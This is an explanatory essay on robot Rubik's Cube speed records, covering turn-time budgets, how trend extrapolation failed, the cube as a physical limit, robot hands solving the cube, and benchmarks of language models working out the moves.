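Corner cutting saves more time than one would expect from the angles involved, because a face moves slowly at the start and end of a turn. When a braking face has an angle φ left in a turn of angle θ, the remaining share of the turn time is √(φ/2θ). For the last 10 degrees of a quarter turn, that is √(10/180), or 24 percent. The next face starts from rest and covers only 10 degrees in the same time. So if the cube can tolerate both faces being up to 10 degrees out of line, each turn can begin early by about 24 percent of the turn time. A tolerance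 of 5 degrees would save 17 percent, and 20 degrees would save 33 percent.

Corner cutting is therefore a substitute for a stronger motor. Suppose a robot makes 20 moves in 90 milliseconds, starting a new turn every 4.5 milliseconds. Each turn must finish in 4.5 milliseconds if turns don't overlap, but can take 5.9 milliseconds with a 10-degree overlap. The slower turn needs only 58 percent of the torque and 45 percent of the peak power.

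The pieces can catch on one another if a face overshoots or runs a millisecond late and pushes a corner into the path of the next turn. Digital Watch's *Students build world’s fastest Rubik’s Cube solver* reports that the Purdue motors followed a trapezoidal acceleration profile, in which acceleration ramps up, stays level and ramps down. Like Mitsubishi's curves, this avoids the sudden changes that make a motor vibrate.

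The students also tightened the cube. Patrohay described it as "almost hilariously tight" in an interview with The Verge that Digitpatrox reposted. It was too stiff to turn without twisting the wrist. The tension reduced overshooting and gave the motors better control, and a lubricant helped the pieces slide. The team made the cube from reinforced nylon to withstand the stress and connected it to the motors with custom metal shafts.

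Human speedcubers like a loose cube, and Katz and Di Carlo had also been surprised by how tight theirs had to be. When they turned the centres of a loose cube quickly, the outer layers pushed outwards, and one cube flew apart. They had to tighten the adjustment screws well past what felt sensible. Mitsubishi's engineers also removed play from their cube, so three teams arrived at much the same solution.

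The published accounts of Purdubik's Cube that describe its cameras and motors don't give a move count or a turn time. If the solve took 20 moves, it averaged just over 5 milliseconds per move, including the time for reading the colours. Each quarter turn may have taken somewhat longer than that, because the turns overlapped. Boorghani's *How college students built the fastest Rubik’s Cube-solving robot yet*, another copy of The Verge's article, says that the record did not come simply from a robot that moves faster. That seems right, but the robot must have moved faster too, because its turning took less than 103 milliseconds and TOKUFASTbot's probably took at least 180. Overlapping TOKUFASTbot's turns by 10 degrees would reduce 180 milliseconds only to about 140.

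### Four milliseconds a turn

Mitsubishi Electric's second robot, TOKUFASTbot Ver.2, can make a quarter turn in 4 milliseconds, according to *Tas notika vienā acumirklī* on the Latvian news site Jauns.lv. The article credits the robot's 0.081-second record to fast image processing, powerful motors and precise control. The turn time is the least certain figure here because it comes from a single news report, but it can be checked against the total solve time.

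Twenty quarter turns of 4 milliseconds each would take 80 milliseconds if done one after another, leaving 1 millisecond for the cameras and the computer. If six of the moves were half turns, the turning alone would take 90 milliseconds, longer than the whole record solve. The solution could have been unusually short, but Guinness called the scramble exceptionally difficult. So if the reported turn time is right, the robot almost certainly overlapped its turns.

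If two pairs of opposite faces turn together and the other turns overlap by 10 degrees, those 90 milliseconds fall to about 66. That leaves roughly 15 milliseconds for everything else, a third of what the MIT machine needed for imaging and computing. The split depends on these assumptions, but a 4-millisecond turn is consistent with the record.

Here are the budgets of the five machines side by side. Figures marked "est." rest on the assumptions above.

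| Robot | Total | Moves | Quarter turn | Total ÷ moves | Time not spent turning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sub1 Reloaded | 637 ms | 21 | 25–30 ms (est.) | 30 ms | – |
| MIT machine | 380 ms | 21 | 10 ms | 18 ms | 145 ms, of which 100 ms waits (est.) |
| TOKUFASTbot | 305 ms | 20 (est.) | 9 ms | 15 ms | 105–125 ms (est.) |
| Purdubik's Cube | 103 ms | 20 (est.) | – | 5 ms | – |
| TOKUFASTbot Ver.2 | 81 ms | 20 (est.) | 4 ms (one report) | 4 ms | 15 ms (est.) |

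### Bought parts and home-made ones

The teams could buy most of what they needed, and some of it was cheap:

| Robot | Bought or reused | Made or adapted by the team |
|---|---|---|
| CUBESTORMER 3 | Smartphone, Lego control bricks | Four hands |
| Sub1 Reloaded | Car microcontroller, Rokicki's solver | Complete machine around them |
| MIT machine | Second-hand motors, game-console cameras, cheap cube, min2phase solver | Motor controllers, AND-gate circuit, shafts |
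| TOKUFASTbot | Mitsubishi's own motors, amplifiers, controllers, cameras and computer | Colour recognition, motion curves, claws |
| Purdubik's Cube | Industrial cameras, Rob-Twophase solver | Cube, shafts, colour-reading program |

Two of the MIT machine's motors came from Katz's old robot arm and four from eBay. The motors' position sensors cost $14 each and the cameras $7 each. Di Carlo wrote that he and Katz bought the cheapest cube they could find on Amazon Prime because they expected to destroy many, but New Atlas quotes him as saying that they went through only four cubes in hundreds of solves.

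TOKUFASTbot used much higher-quality parts, but they were standard factory equipment. Nakaue lists the motors, amplifiers, controllers, cameras and computer by model number. The company had learned to make motors move fast and stop precisely through its work on coil-winding machines, which have to lay wire in exact positions.

Purdubik's Cube had more custom hardware, and its builders had industrial experience. Three of the four students met through Purdue's co-op programme, which combines study with work in industry. One of them, Aden Hurd, told Purdue University (2025) that it had given them the technical skills they needed. According to Jorge, they paid for part of the robot with money from their work placements. Guinness World Records' *US students build robot that solves puzzle cubes* describes their motion control as industrial-grade.

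From 2016 to 2024, the record depended more on choosing and controlling motors than on advances in the motors themselves. Katz and Di Carlo beat Sub1 Reloaded with second-hand motors. Without the waits between turns, their machine would have taken about 280 milliseconds, less than the 305 milliseconds TOKUFASTbot took six years later. Over those years, the record holder's quarter turn fell from 10 milliseconds to 9, which requires only 23 percent more acceleration.

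Going from 9 milliseconds to 4 takes five times the acceleration, and the first TOKUFASTbot was already running its motors at maximum torque. If some of its 9 milliseconds was settling time, better control could have removed that part. The rest of the gain would have required stronger motors, lighter moving parts or both.

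## How well would extrapolating the records have worked?

Extrapolation would have worked badly. Extending the trend from 2009 to 2016 would have predicted a solve in under 2 milliseconds by November 2026, about 47 times faster than the actual record. Extending the slower improvement from 2016 to 2024 would have predicted a time for April 2025 that was 2.7 times slower than the Purdue robot's time.

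### Testing the trend lines on later records

A back-test applies a forecasting method to the past. It uses only the data available at some earlier date and compares the forecast with what happened next. If the record keeps halving at a constant rate, the forecast is:

**forecast = last record ÷ 2^(elapsed time ÷ halving time)**

The record fell from RuBot II's 64 seconds to Sub1 Reloaded's 0.637 seconds in 94.1 months, which is 6.65 halvings, or one every 14.1 months. TOKUFASTbot set its first record 90.4 months after Sub1 Reloaded's, enough time for another 6.4 halvings at that rate. The forecast for May 2024 is therefore 0.637 ÷ 2^6.4, or about 0.008 seconds, but TOKUFASTbot took 0.305 seconds.

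The table also shows forecasts from the two later periods, each starting from the last record of its period.

| Trend used | Halving time | Forecast for | Forecast | Actual | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan 2009 – Nov 2016 | 14 months | May 2024 | 0.008 s | 0.305 s | 40 times too fast |
| | | Apr 2025 | 0.004 s | 0.103 s | 23 times too fast |
| | | Nov 2026 | 0.002 s | 0.081 s | 47 times too fast |
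| Nov 2016 – May 2024 | 85 months | Apr 2025 | 0.28 s | 0.103 s | 2.7 times too slow |
| | | Nov 2026 | 0.24 s | 0.081 s | 2.9 times too slow |
| May 2024 – Apr 2025 | 7 months | Nov 2026 | 0.015 s | 0.081 s | 5 times too fast |

The errors point in opposite directions because fast and slow periods alternated, and a line drawn through either kind extends that period's pace into the future. At the slow pace, the record would not have reached 0.103 seconds until 2035.

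A forecast's error depends on how wrong the assumed rate is and how far ahead the forecast extends. If a forecaster assumes a halving time h and the true one is H, then after a time T the forecast is off by a factor of 2^(T/h − T/H). The slow trend's rate was off by a factor of 12, but only eleven months passed before the Purdue run, whereas the fast trend's rate was off by a factor of six over seven and a half years.

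A forecast of no progress would have been more accurate than extending the 2009–2016 trend. Sub1 Reloaded's time of 0.637 seconds is about twice TOKUFASTbot's 2024 time and eight times the current record, but the trend line was much further off on both dates. Assuming no change after April 2025 would also have given a time only 27 percent above the November 2026 record.

Anyone extrapolating the records could have used physics to rule out the most extreme forecast, a solve in 1.7 milliseconds. Even if seeing and computing took no time, the robot would have to make each of 20 successive moves in under a tenth of a millisecond. Peak power rises with the cube of turning speed, so turning one face that fast would take about 450 megawatts, roughly the output of a power station.

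### Who was trying, and why

Extrapolation assumes that people will keep putting about as much effort into a problem as before, but hardly anyone was working on robot speedcubing for much of the long pause. Smithsonian magazine's *Robot Sets New Rubik's Cube Speed Record* dates the start of Mitsubishi Electric's TOKUFASTbot project to September 2022, about four years after the MIT record it was meant to beat. According to the company's Japanese announcement, young engineers came up with the idea of a record attempt themselves.

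The Purdue record also depended on one person's interest. Matthew Patrohay recalls in Tarita (2025), *This Tiny Robot Solved a Rubik's Cube in 0.103 Seconds*, that he saw a video of the MIT machine in high school and wanted to beat it someday. He couldn't try until he was at a university with the equipment and teammates he needed. The students then designed a robot within months and built the final version in a single semester, according to Popular Science.

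The main reward is publicity. Mitsubishi Electric wanted to demonstrate the fast, precise motor control it uses to wind coils. Life.ru's *Кручу-верчу, рекорд побить хочу* (2026) reports that the company would show its second robot at SEMICON Japan, a trade fair opening on 9 December, 13 days after the record run. Infineon had used Sub1 Reloaded in the same way. Students may be working to a degree deadline. Matthew Pidden built his 4×4×4 robot in 15 weeks as part of his final undergraduate project, according to Popular Science's *Brothers build a robot to solve Rubik's cubes in record-setting time*. The dates of trade fairs and university terms are unrelated to trends in motors or cameras.

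Some records are slow because few people have tried to improve them, as was the case with robots solving the megaminx, a 12-faced puzzle. Until 2026, robots were slower at it than the best people. According to CNews's *Робот МФТИ побил мировой рекорд по сборке мегаминкса* (2026), a team of seven at the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology set out to build a faster robot in September 2025 with 3.7 million roubles. By July 2026, their robot took less than half the human record time of 21.04 seconds.

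Knowing who was building a robot would have been more useful to a forecaster than the previous ten years of records. In early 2024 the record had barely improved for six years, but Mitsubishi's engineers had been working on a robot for well over a year.

### Gains that a builder can make only once

The megaminx robot also shows how much time a new design can save by removing a large source of delay. CNews gives the earlier robot's time as 8 minutes 4 seconds. The new one took 9.6 seconds, so it was about 50 times as fast, not 68 times as the press reports claim. Most of that gain presumably came from no longer having to reorient the puzzle, an improvement that can be made only once.

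Extrapolating from the two megaminx times would suggest that the next robot will be another 50 times faster and solve the puzzle in 0.19 seconds. At roughly 94 moves, the number the best earlier methods needed, it would have to average 2 milliseconds per move, twice as fast as the best 3×3×3 robot. The Moscow robot averaged about 100 milliseconds per move on the same assumption, so there is still plenty of room for improvement. But the gains will have to come from faster turning and better timing, which are harder to achieve than adding a motor for each face.

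The 3×3×3 record went through the same change around 2016, when direct drive replaced gripping hands. The 2009–2016 trend line includes that gain, so extending it assumes that builders could repeat the gain every few years. Later savings are also limited. The MIT machine spent roughly 100 milliseconds waiting between turns, so eliminating the waits could save at most that much.

A series of one-time gains can still look exponential if new ones keep coming, but the back-tests show that the gains in robot records came irregularly.

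### The best of many attempts

A record is the fastest of many solves, and it can only improve. This affects the series even when the robot doesn't change.

If a robot's solving times vary randomly and nobody adjusts it, the chance of a new best in the m solves after its first n is m ÷ (n + m). After six solves, it takes another six to have an even chance of beating the best time. After 100, it takes another 100. Records will therefore come quickly at first and then more and more slowly. This looks like technical progress running into a limit, even though the robot hasn't improved and no limit is slowing the records.

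The Pidden brothers' six solves give a rough idea of how much selecting the best attempt matters. Their third solve took 55 seconds and their sixth took 45.3, which is 18 percent less. If the robot had been the same throughout, the sixth solve would have had a one in six chance of being the fastest. Libertatea's *Un robot pornit ca proiect de facultate a spulberat recordul mondial* mentions unsuccessful attempts before the brothers refined the robot's performance, so some of the gain was probably real. Even if all of it came from selection, three such reductions in a row would not halve the solving time. Selection of this size can shift the date of a record by months, but it can't explain a forecast that was wrong by a factor of 40.

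Selection also lets builders accept unreliable machines. Mitsubishi's team had one hour for its attempts in 2024, according to Smithsonian magazine. If each attempt took five minutes to set up, the team could make about 12, and a robot that completed one solve in five would have a 93 percent chance of finishing at least once. Builders can therefore run the motors at speeds that would make the robot too unreliable for a factory.

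The record series omits unsuccessful attempts. Popular Science reports that Patrohay had hoped to get below a tenth of a second. If the record had already been 0.1 seconds, his team's time of 0.103 would not appear in the series, and 2025 would look like another year without progress. A flat stretch can therefore mean that nobody tried or that several teams tried and failed.

### How common are jumps in other technologies?

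The research group AI Impacts has looked for sudden jumps in technological progress, measuring each by how many years the same progress would have taken at the earlier rate. By 2020 it had examined 37 trends and found ten events, such as the first nuclear weapons, that each produced a jump of more than a century. About a third of the trends contained a jump that large, and about half contained one of at least ten years.

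These shares are too high for technology in general, because AI Impacts deliberately looked for trends likely to contain jumps. Even so, large jumps contributed only about 14 percent of total progress in an average trend.

By this measure, the robot jumps are modest. The Purdue record was about ten years ahead of the 2016–2024 trend, just at AI Impacts' lower threshold, but only about two years ahead of the average pace since 2009. Beer's Sub1 was nearly five years ahead of the pace between CubeStormer II and Gromko's robot. How surprising a jump looks depends on which earlier records the forecaster compares it with, and a short series offers little basis for choosing.

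### Is the cube itself the limit?

TOKUFASTbot's first attempt jammed, but this doesn't show that the cube had reached its limit. Slightly misaligned turns could have caused the jam. According to Smithsonian magazine, the engineers needed only about 20 minutes of adjustments before the second attempt succeeded. The jam is nonetheless the usual example in several reports suggesting that the cube, rather than the robot, now limits the record.

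Purdue's experience is stronger evidence, because the students there kept breaking cubes until they fitted a custom core. Tarita reports that Patrohay thought a carbon-fibre composite cube would survive higher speeds and allow shorter times. After the 2026 record, Jorge called the cube's physical strength the growing obstacle, though this seems to be his own judgement rather than that of Mitsubishi's engineers.

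People have announced this limit too early before. After the 0.305-second record, Popular Science's *In blink of an eye, robot sets new Rubik's cube Guinness World Record* concluded that the remaining question was how much strain a cube could withstand. Eleven months later the Purdue students cut the record by two-thirds with a stronger cube. The limit was real for the cubes people were using, but the rules allow stronger ones.

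The reported turning speeds suggest that it has since moved again. Tarita gives the Purdue robot's acceleration as 12 million degrees per second squared, or about 209,000 radians per second squared. The formula for turn time then gives 5.5 milliseconds for a quarter turn, though the actual time would be somewhat longer because the motors slowed down more gradually than they sped up. Life.ru and Jauns.lv both give 4 milliseconds for Mitsubishi's TOKUFASTbot Ver.2, probably from the same company announcement. Mitsubishi's cube must therefore have withstood about 1.9 times the acceleration that Purdue's did.

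### Estimating the fastest possible solve

Estimating a floor for the record requires assumptions about the solution, the overlap between turns, the turn time and the overhead. For example, a 20-move solution might have 14 quarter turns and 6 half turns, with two pairs of opposite faces turning together. If each turn starts when the previous one has 10 degrees left, the turning takes as long as about 16.5 quarter turns made one after another.

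This model fits both recent records. It gives about 90 milliseconds of turning for Purdue's robot and 66 for Mitsubishi's, leaving 13 and 15 milliseconds for cameras, computing and communication. If these figures are right, faster turns account for the whole improvement from 103 to 81 milliseconds.

A builder could improve on this without a stronger cube. Starting each turn 20 degrees early instead of 10 would reduce the total turning to about 14.8 quarter turns. Overhead could perhaps fall to 5 milliseconds. The Purdue cameras already recorded images of only 128 by 124 pixels, with very short exposures, so most of the remaining overhead probably comes from reading out the images, finding a solution and starting the motors.

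A stronger cube can be turned faster. The forces on a piece of a given size and weight are proportional to its acceleration, so a cube that can withstand four times the force can make each turn in half the time, if the motors are strong enough.

| Cube and robot | Quarter turn | Turning | Overhead | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOKUFASTbot Ver.2, as estimated | 4 ms | 66 ms | 15 ms | 81 ms |
| Same cube, more overlap, less overhead | 4 ms | 59 ms | 5 ms | 64 ms |
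| Cube that takes 2 times the force | 2.8 ms | 42 ms | 5 ms | 47 ms |
| Cube that takes 4 times the force | 2 ms | 30 ms | 5 ms | 35 ms |
| Cube that takes 10 times the force | 1.3 ms | 19 ms | 5 ms | 24 ms |

The last row is theoretically possible but unlikely in practice, because the motors would probably become the limit before the cube did. Ten times the acceleration takes about 32 times the peak power, or roughly 145 kilowatts to move one face, not including the power needed to spin the motor's own rotor. Four times the acceleration takes 37 kilowatts, which is still a lot for a motor that must also be light enough to stop within a millisecond.

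A smaller cube would help with both problems, if Guinness accepted one. Halving the cube's width would cut the torque needed to give a face the same acceleration to 1/32, and the stress in the face's pieces to 1/4.

An easy scramble matters less. One that needed one fewer quarter turn and one fewer half turn would take 7 milliseconds off the 64-millisecond total and about 2 milliseconds off the 24-millisecond total.

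A reasonable range for the shortest possible solving time is 35 to 65 milliseconds, with 24 as an extreme case. The most uncertain assumption is how much overlap between turns a cube tolerates at these speeds, because even a stronger cube can jam if its faces are too far out of line.

### Steady halving or a levelling curve?

With a floor, the record would approach a fixed value instead of zero:

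**record = floor + (starting record − floor) ÷ 2^(elapsed time ÷ halving time)**

This curve is almost exponential when times are far above the floor, but near the floor each halving applies only to the small part of the time that builders can still remove.

The ten official records can't show which curve is right. An exponential fitted to them typically misses by a factor of 2.0, and a curve with a floor of 50 milliseconds misses by a factor of 1.8. That difference comes mostly from RuBot II, whose slow time makes the early part of the series steeper. Without it, both curves miss by a factor of about 1.6. The curve with a floor also has one more adjustable number, so it should fit slightly better even if no floor exists.

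Future records could distinguish the two curves, but not soon. Suppose both start from today's 81 milliseconds with a halving time of 26 months, as estimated by the straight-line fit to all ten records.

| Date | Exponential | Curve with a 50 ms floor |
|---|---|---|
| Nov 2028 | 43 ms | 66 ms |
| Nov 2029 | 31 ms | 62 ms |
| Nov 2030 | 23 ms | 59 ms |

The forecasts would differ by a factor of about 1.5 in 2028, which is within the usual scatter of the records, and by a factor of 2.6 in 2030. By then the exponential would also have fallen below even the 24-millisecond floor, so steady halving can't last much beyond 2030 unless someone builds a very different cube or robot.

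A long pause before then would not prove that the record had reached its floor. In early 2024 the MIT machine's 0.38 seconds had stood for about six years, and a levelling curve would have fitted the series well, but it would have been wrong. The machine's time budget could have shown this. With 10-millisecond quarter turns, 45 milliseconds for images and computing, no waits and the 10-degree overlap assumed above, a similar robot could have finished in about 210 milliseconds. That calculation would have shown how much room for improvement was left with motors from 2018, but it could not have predicted that two teams were about to set faster times.

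## Does speed at this task carry over to other tasks?

Very little of the speed carries over to other tasks, though some of the engineering does. Direct drive, which took the 3×3×3 record below a second, doesn't work on a 4×4×4 cube. Robot hands that could in principle do other jobs still take minutes to solve the cube. Language models can write a program that solves it, but they have been poor at working out the moves themselves.

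### A cube with one more layer

Between March 2014 and May 2025, the 3×3×3 record time fell by a factor of 32, while the 4×4×4 record fell from 78.68 to 45.30 seconds, a factor of 1.7. The 4×4×4 record was 24 times as long as the 3×3×3 record at the start of that period and 440 times as long at the end.

Longer solutions explain only a small part of that gap. The learned solver in *A Machine Learning Approach That Beats Large Rubik's Cubes* averaged 46.51 moves on the 4×4×4, counting each 90-degree turn of a single layer as one move. That is only about twice the 21.5 quarter turns that DeepCubeA, another learned solver, averaged on the 3×3×3.

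The main obstacle is mechanical. Direct drive needs centre pieces that never change places, and a 4×4×4 has none. Each face has four separate centre pieces, and turning an inner layer carries two of them to the next face. A claw that gripped all four would block that turn. Motors on the faces also couldn't turn the cube's six inner layers, because each motor moves only the outer layer it is attached to.

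The Pidden brothers' robot instead gripped its cube from the outside. Libertatea describes four mechanical arms around a central frame, and Telegrafi's *Fitoi titullin e Guinness World Records* also mentions four arms in the video of the run, so Popular Science's count of two is probably wrong.

Direct drive worked immediately on the megaminx, even though it has 12 faces to a cube's six, because each face has a fixed centre. Whether the design carries over to another puzzle depends on how that puzzle is built rather than how hard it is to solve.

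Mechanics can't fully explain the slow 4×4×4 record, however. If the Piddens' solution had about 47 moves, their robot took nearly a second per move. CUBESTORMER 3, which also gripped its cube from outside, averaged about 160 milliseconds per move on the 3×3×3. At that pace, 47 moves would take 7.5 seconds, and an inefficient 100-move solution would take 16. These estimates are optimistic because a larger cube is harder to hold and a robot may need two movements to turn an inner layer alone. But the current record came from one undergraduate project, and a determined team could probably solve the cube several times faster with existing technology.

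### A hand trained in simulation

In 2019 the AI company OpenAI used a five-fingered robot hand, built by the British firm Shadow Robot, to turn a 3×3×3 cube. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) tested whether a robot could learn a difficult physical skill entirely in simulation, and were not aiming for speed.

The system had two neural networks. One used images from three cameras to estimate where the cube was and which way it faced. The other used this estimate and the positions of the fingertips to move the hand's joints. It learned by reinforcement learning, or trial and error with rewards for success.

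A simulation never matches a real hand and a real cube exactly, so OpenAI varied the simulation, a technique called domain randomisation. In its new version of the technique, training started in a single simulated environment, and the program automatically widened the range of conditions as the network got better at handling them. By the end, the virtual cube could be 4.9 to 6.6 centimetres wide, and gravity could be about 60 to 140 percent of its strength on Earth. The training amounted to some 13,000 years of simulated practice, according to Smith in *Handle with care*.

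Kociemba's algorithm chose the moves. The hand received them as a series of steps, each of which was either a quarter turn of the top face or a flip that brought another face to the top. The researchers tested one randomly chosen scramble that took 43 steps, 26 turns and 17 flips, and gave each version of the system ten trials:

| Training | Sensing of face angles | Average steps completed | Trials reaching halfway | Complete trials |
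|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranges set by hand, about 2 weeks | Sensors in the cube | 1.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Automatic ranges, about 2 weeks | Sensors in the cube | 3.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Automatic ranges, several months | Sensors in the cube | 26.8 | 6 | 2 |
| Automatic ranges, several months | Cameras only | 12.8 | 2 | 0 |

In these trials the hand started with a solved cube and scrambled it. Scrambling takes the same kind of movements as solving, and the researchers didn't have to set up a scrambled cube correctly each time.

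OpenAI's blog post misleadingly called this a "maximally difficult scramble" because of its 26 rotations. Akkaya and colleagues themselves say that only about three positions need 26 quarter turns. The test scramble was random, so it almost certainly had a shorter solution, and 26 was just the length of the sequence the hand had to follow.

The robot hand took around four minutes on average to solve a cube, according to BBC News' *Robot hand solves Rubik’s cube, but not the grand challenge*. The MIT machine, which held the record at the time, was about 630 times as fast. The hand's control network issued a command every 80 milliseconds, so it could issue only about one during a solve as short as today's record.

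The hand could tolerate some disturbance, whereas a record machine works only if everything stays where its builders put it. The researchers put a rubber glove on the hand, tied its fingers together, covered it with a blanket and poked the cube with a pen and a plush giraffe. OpenAI reports that the hand could still make most turns and flips, though nobody counted the failures.

Even so, learned skills can depend on details that nobody meant to test. OpenAI had earlier trained a network to turn a plain block to one requested orientation after another, and it averaged 18.8 successes in a row. When Akkaya and colleagues reran the network on the same task with the same model of hand, after changes to the hand and the rest of the equipment, it averaged 4.0. Their best automatically trained network averaged 32.0 on the changed equipment, so wider training did help.

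### Did the hand solve the cube?

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected to the title of OpenAI's announcement, and *Rubik's Cube Solving Robot Hand Sparks Debate in the AI Community* (Wiltz, 2019) sets out his criticisms. His main point was that the hand had not learned to solve anything, because a conventional algorithm supplied the moves. He added that the hand succeeded only 20 percent of the time on the hardest scramble, that OpenAI had not shown the skill on other objects, and that both hand and cube had been specially modified. He called the work impressive but thought a title about "manipulating" the cube would have been more accurate.

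Wojciech Zaremba, who led OpenAI's robotics work, replied that the system also worked without sensors in the cube, but less well, and that better computer vision should close the gap. Marcus then claimed that the success rate without sensors was zero, and Zaremba answered, "Not true Gary." OpenAI's own results support Marcus on the full scramble, which the hand never completed using cameras alone. It did get halfway in two of ten trials, which may be what Zaremba had in mind. The cube in those trials wasn't quite standard either, because the researchers had cut a corner off each centre sticker so the cameras could tell how far a face had turned.

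Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, complained of "bad faith criticism", according to The Next Web. Zachary Lipton of Carnegie Mellon University found the research interesting but disliked the "weapons-grade press releases" publicising it. The Washington Post had reported in a headline that the hand had learned to solve the cube on its own, which was the misunderstanding that Marcus was worried about.

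Marcus was right about the title, but his main point does little to weaken the result. The research paper states that finding the moves was not the problem it addressed. An ordinary computer can work out a solution in a few hundredths of a second, but robots could barely hold a cube in one hand and turn its faces. His point about other objects matters more here. OpenAI trained a separate network for each task, so the cube network was no evidence that the hand could open a jar.

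### Hands and paws in 2026

The best measured result with a robot hand since then is on a smaller cube, the 2×2×2, which has only the eight corner pieces. *FINGR* (Liang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) solved it with a 22-joint hand on a robot arm. The thumb and middle finger held the cube while the other three fingers turned its layers. A separate program chose the moves, and cameras tracked the cube by coded markers on its surface.

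Liang and colleagues trained the hand's network on 435 turns that a person had made by remote control, wearing a motion-capture glove, rather than on thousands of years of simulated practice. An ordinary version of the network completed 79.7 percent of its turns within ten seconds. Giving it the cube's position relative to each fingertip raised that to 92.7 percent. Also training it to predict how the forces, the layer and the fingers would change over the next second raised it to 99.0 percent, or 297 turns out of 300.

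The complete system solved all ten cubes it tried, in 137 seconds on average. That time includes picking up the cube and, in nine of the ten solves, setting it down on the table to take a new grip. The average quarter turn took 4.7 seconds, more than a thousand times as long as the 4 milliseconds reported for Mitsubishi Electric's second robot.

Recovering from mistakes made a large difference. During the ten solves, 181 of 185 turns succeeded, or 98 percent. At that rate, only about two in three solves would finish without a failed turn. The others succeeded because the system checked the cube after each sequence and planned again if something had gone wrong. OpenAI's hand can't have been much less reliable at each step, since a 96 percent success rate per step gives about a 20 percent chance of completing 43 steps. But its trial ended if it dropped the cube or spent 128 seconds on one step.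 The San Diego system also had an easier puzzle and a table to put it on, so the two results don't show how much robot hands in general have improved.

A robot without hands has solved a much bigger cube, 40 centimetres wide and weighing 4.6 kilograms. Digitec's *ETH robot dog solves Rubik's Cube with its paws* describes how researchers at ETH Zurich trained ANYmal, a four-legged robot, to hold the cube with one front paw and turn its layers with the other legs. The robot walked round the cube to photograph the sides and tipped it over to see the bottom, and Kociemba's algorithm again supplied the moves. In separate tests, ANYmal succeeded at 13 of 15 anticlockwise turns and 10 of 15 clockwise ones. At those rates, it would have been very unlikely to finish a run of about 30 steps unless it repeated failed turns or the tests were harder than the full solve.

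| Robot | Cube | Complete solves | Typical time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow hand (OpenAI, 2019) | 3×3×3 with sensors | 2 of 10 | about 4 min |
| Hand on an arm (San Diego, 2026) | 2×2×2 with markers | 10 of 10 | 137 s |
| ANYmal (Zurich, 2026) | 40 cm wide | 3 | 8–9 min |

Companies have begun to show robotic hands that can do several jobs. According to TechRadar's *Cette main robotique qui s’essuie les doigts après avoir touché un œuf*, the robotics company Genesis AI had its hands solve a Rubik's cube, cook scrambled eggs, make a smoothie and do laboratory work. If the same hands and the same model did all of this, it is better evidence of general skill than any speed record. But a successful demonstration by the company doesn't show how often the hands fail.

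Hands are so much slower than direct-drive robots partly because they need more sensing. A claw locked into a centre piece can't slip to another part of the cube, and the motor's sensor measures how far the face has turned. A finger can slip, and it hides part of the cube from the cameras while it works. OpenAI's researchers had trouble estimating the angles of the faces for this reason. Touch sensors help, and the San Diego hand had them, but Rich Walker, the director of Shadow Robot, told Smith that there is no engineering science yet for working out what sensing a given object requires. Walker sells robot hands and Smith was writing for a technology company, so both have an interest in the subject, but the slow times above support Walker's claim.

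### Language models with a cube to solve

A general AI model has no motors, so the comparable test is whether it can work out the moves. Two research groups published such tests in December 2025 under almost the same name.

*CubeBench* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gave language models a simulated 3×3×3 cube. The models could write and run code to turn it, with a limit of 20 rounds and 30 minutes. The scrambles were 1, 2, 3, 4, 8, 12, 16 or 20 moves from solved. The models saw the cube as a string of 54 letters, a picture of all six faces unfolded, a view of one face or a view of one corner.

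Every model failed every deep scramble. On easy scrambles given as text, GPT-5 solved 75 percent, gpt-oss-120b and Grok-4 solved 20 percent, Kimi K2 solved 15 percent and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 10 percent. Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1 and several others solved 5 percent, and the rest solved none. Every score is a multiple of 5 percent, which suggests only 20 puzzles per condition, so small differences between models mean little.

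GPT-5 did well on easy scrambles by brute force. It simulated about 86,000 turns per puzzle on average, while a small neural network trained only on the cube matched its 75 percent success rate with about five. Each extra move multiplies the number of possible sequences by about 13, so going from four moves to eight multiplies it by around 30,000. GPT-5 never pruned its search well enough, and would have needed something like Korf's pattern databases to rule out most of these sequences.

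Giving the models a conventional solver made a dramatic difference. In one version, the model had to rearrange the colours into the format that the solver expected. In the other, the solver did this itself. These are the results on deep scrambles:

| Model | Input | No solver | Solver with its own format | Solver that converts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Text | 0% | 95% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Text | 0% | 85% | 100% |
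| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Text | 0% | 65% | 100% |
| GPT-5 | Unfolded picture | 0% | 70% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Unfolded picture | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Unfolded picture | 0% | 0% | 0% |

From the corner view, all three models scored zero even with the solver. TOKUFASTbot's two cameras have this view, and its program reads the colours from it in a fraction of a second. The program has a great advantage because its cameras never move and its builders designed it for that view. The models had to work out where each square was from an unfamiliar picture, then change the view to find the squares they couldn't see.

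*Cube Bench* (Anand and Shareghi, 2025) tested seeing the cube separately from choosing a move. It covered seven models that accept images: Gemini 2.5 Pro, GLM-4.5V, Gemma 3, Llama 4 Scout and three versions of Qwen. When the cube was one move from solved and Gemini had both a picture and text, it picked the right move from four options 96 percent of the time. The other six models scored between 18 and 33 percent, compared with 25 percent for guessing.

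Misreading the cube doesn't explain those scores. On cubes three moves from solved, GLM-4.5V read the whole front face correctly 96 percent of the time, compared with Gemini's 84 percent, yet it chose the right move only 31 percent of the time. Gemini's reading would not have been accurate enough for a record attempt. If it had an independent 84 percent chance of reading each face correctly, it would get all six right about one time in three. TOKUFASTbot's small network would do so about 19 times in 20.

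### Models that write the solver

Newer models have since replaced most of those in the two tests. Long sequences are still difficult for much the same reason as with robot hands, because the chance of a mistake grows with each turn. A model that tracks each turn correctly 98 percent of the time will complete 20 turns without a mistake only about two times in three. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) also includes the cube among its puzzles, and uses a program that follows every turn exactly and rejects any solution with an invalid move. The test is designed on the assumption that reasoning models usually can't handle the hardest levels.

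A model can avoid that problem by writing a program to do the tracking. The Japanese company Sakana AI tested this in its *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (2026). Each model had one chance to write a Python function that takes the colours of a scrambled cube and returns a list of moves. The model could use only Python's standard library, so it had to program both the cube and the search for a solution. The researchers ran each function on 300 scrambles that the models had not seen, and an independent program checked the answers.

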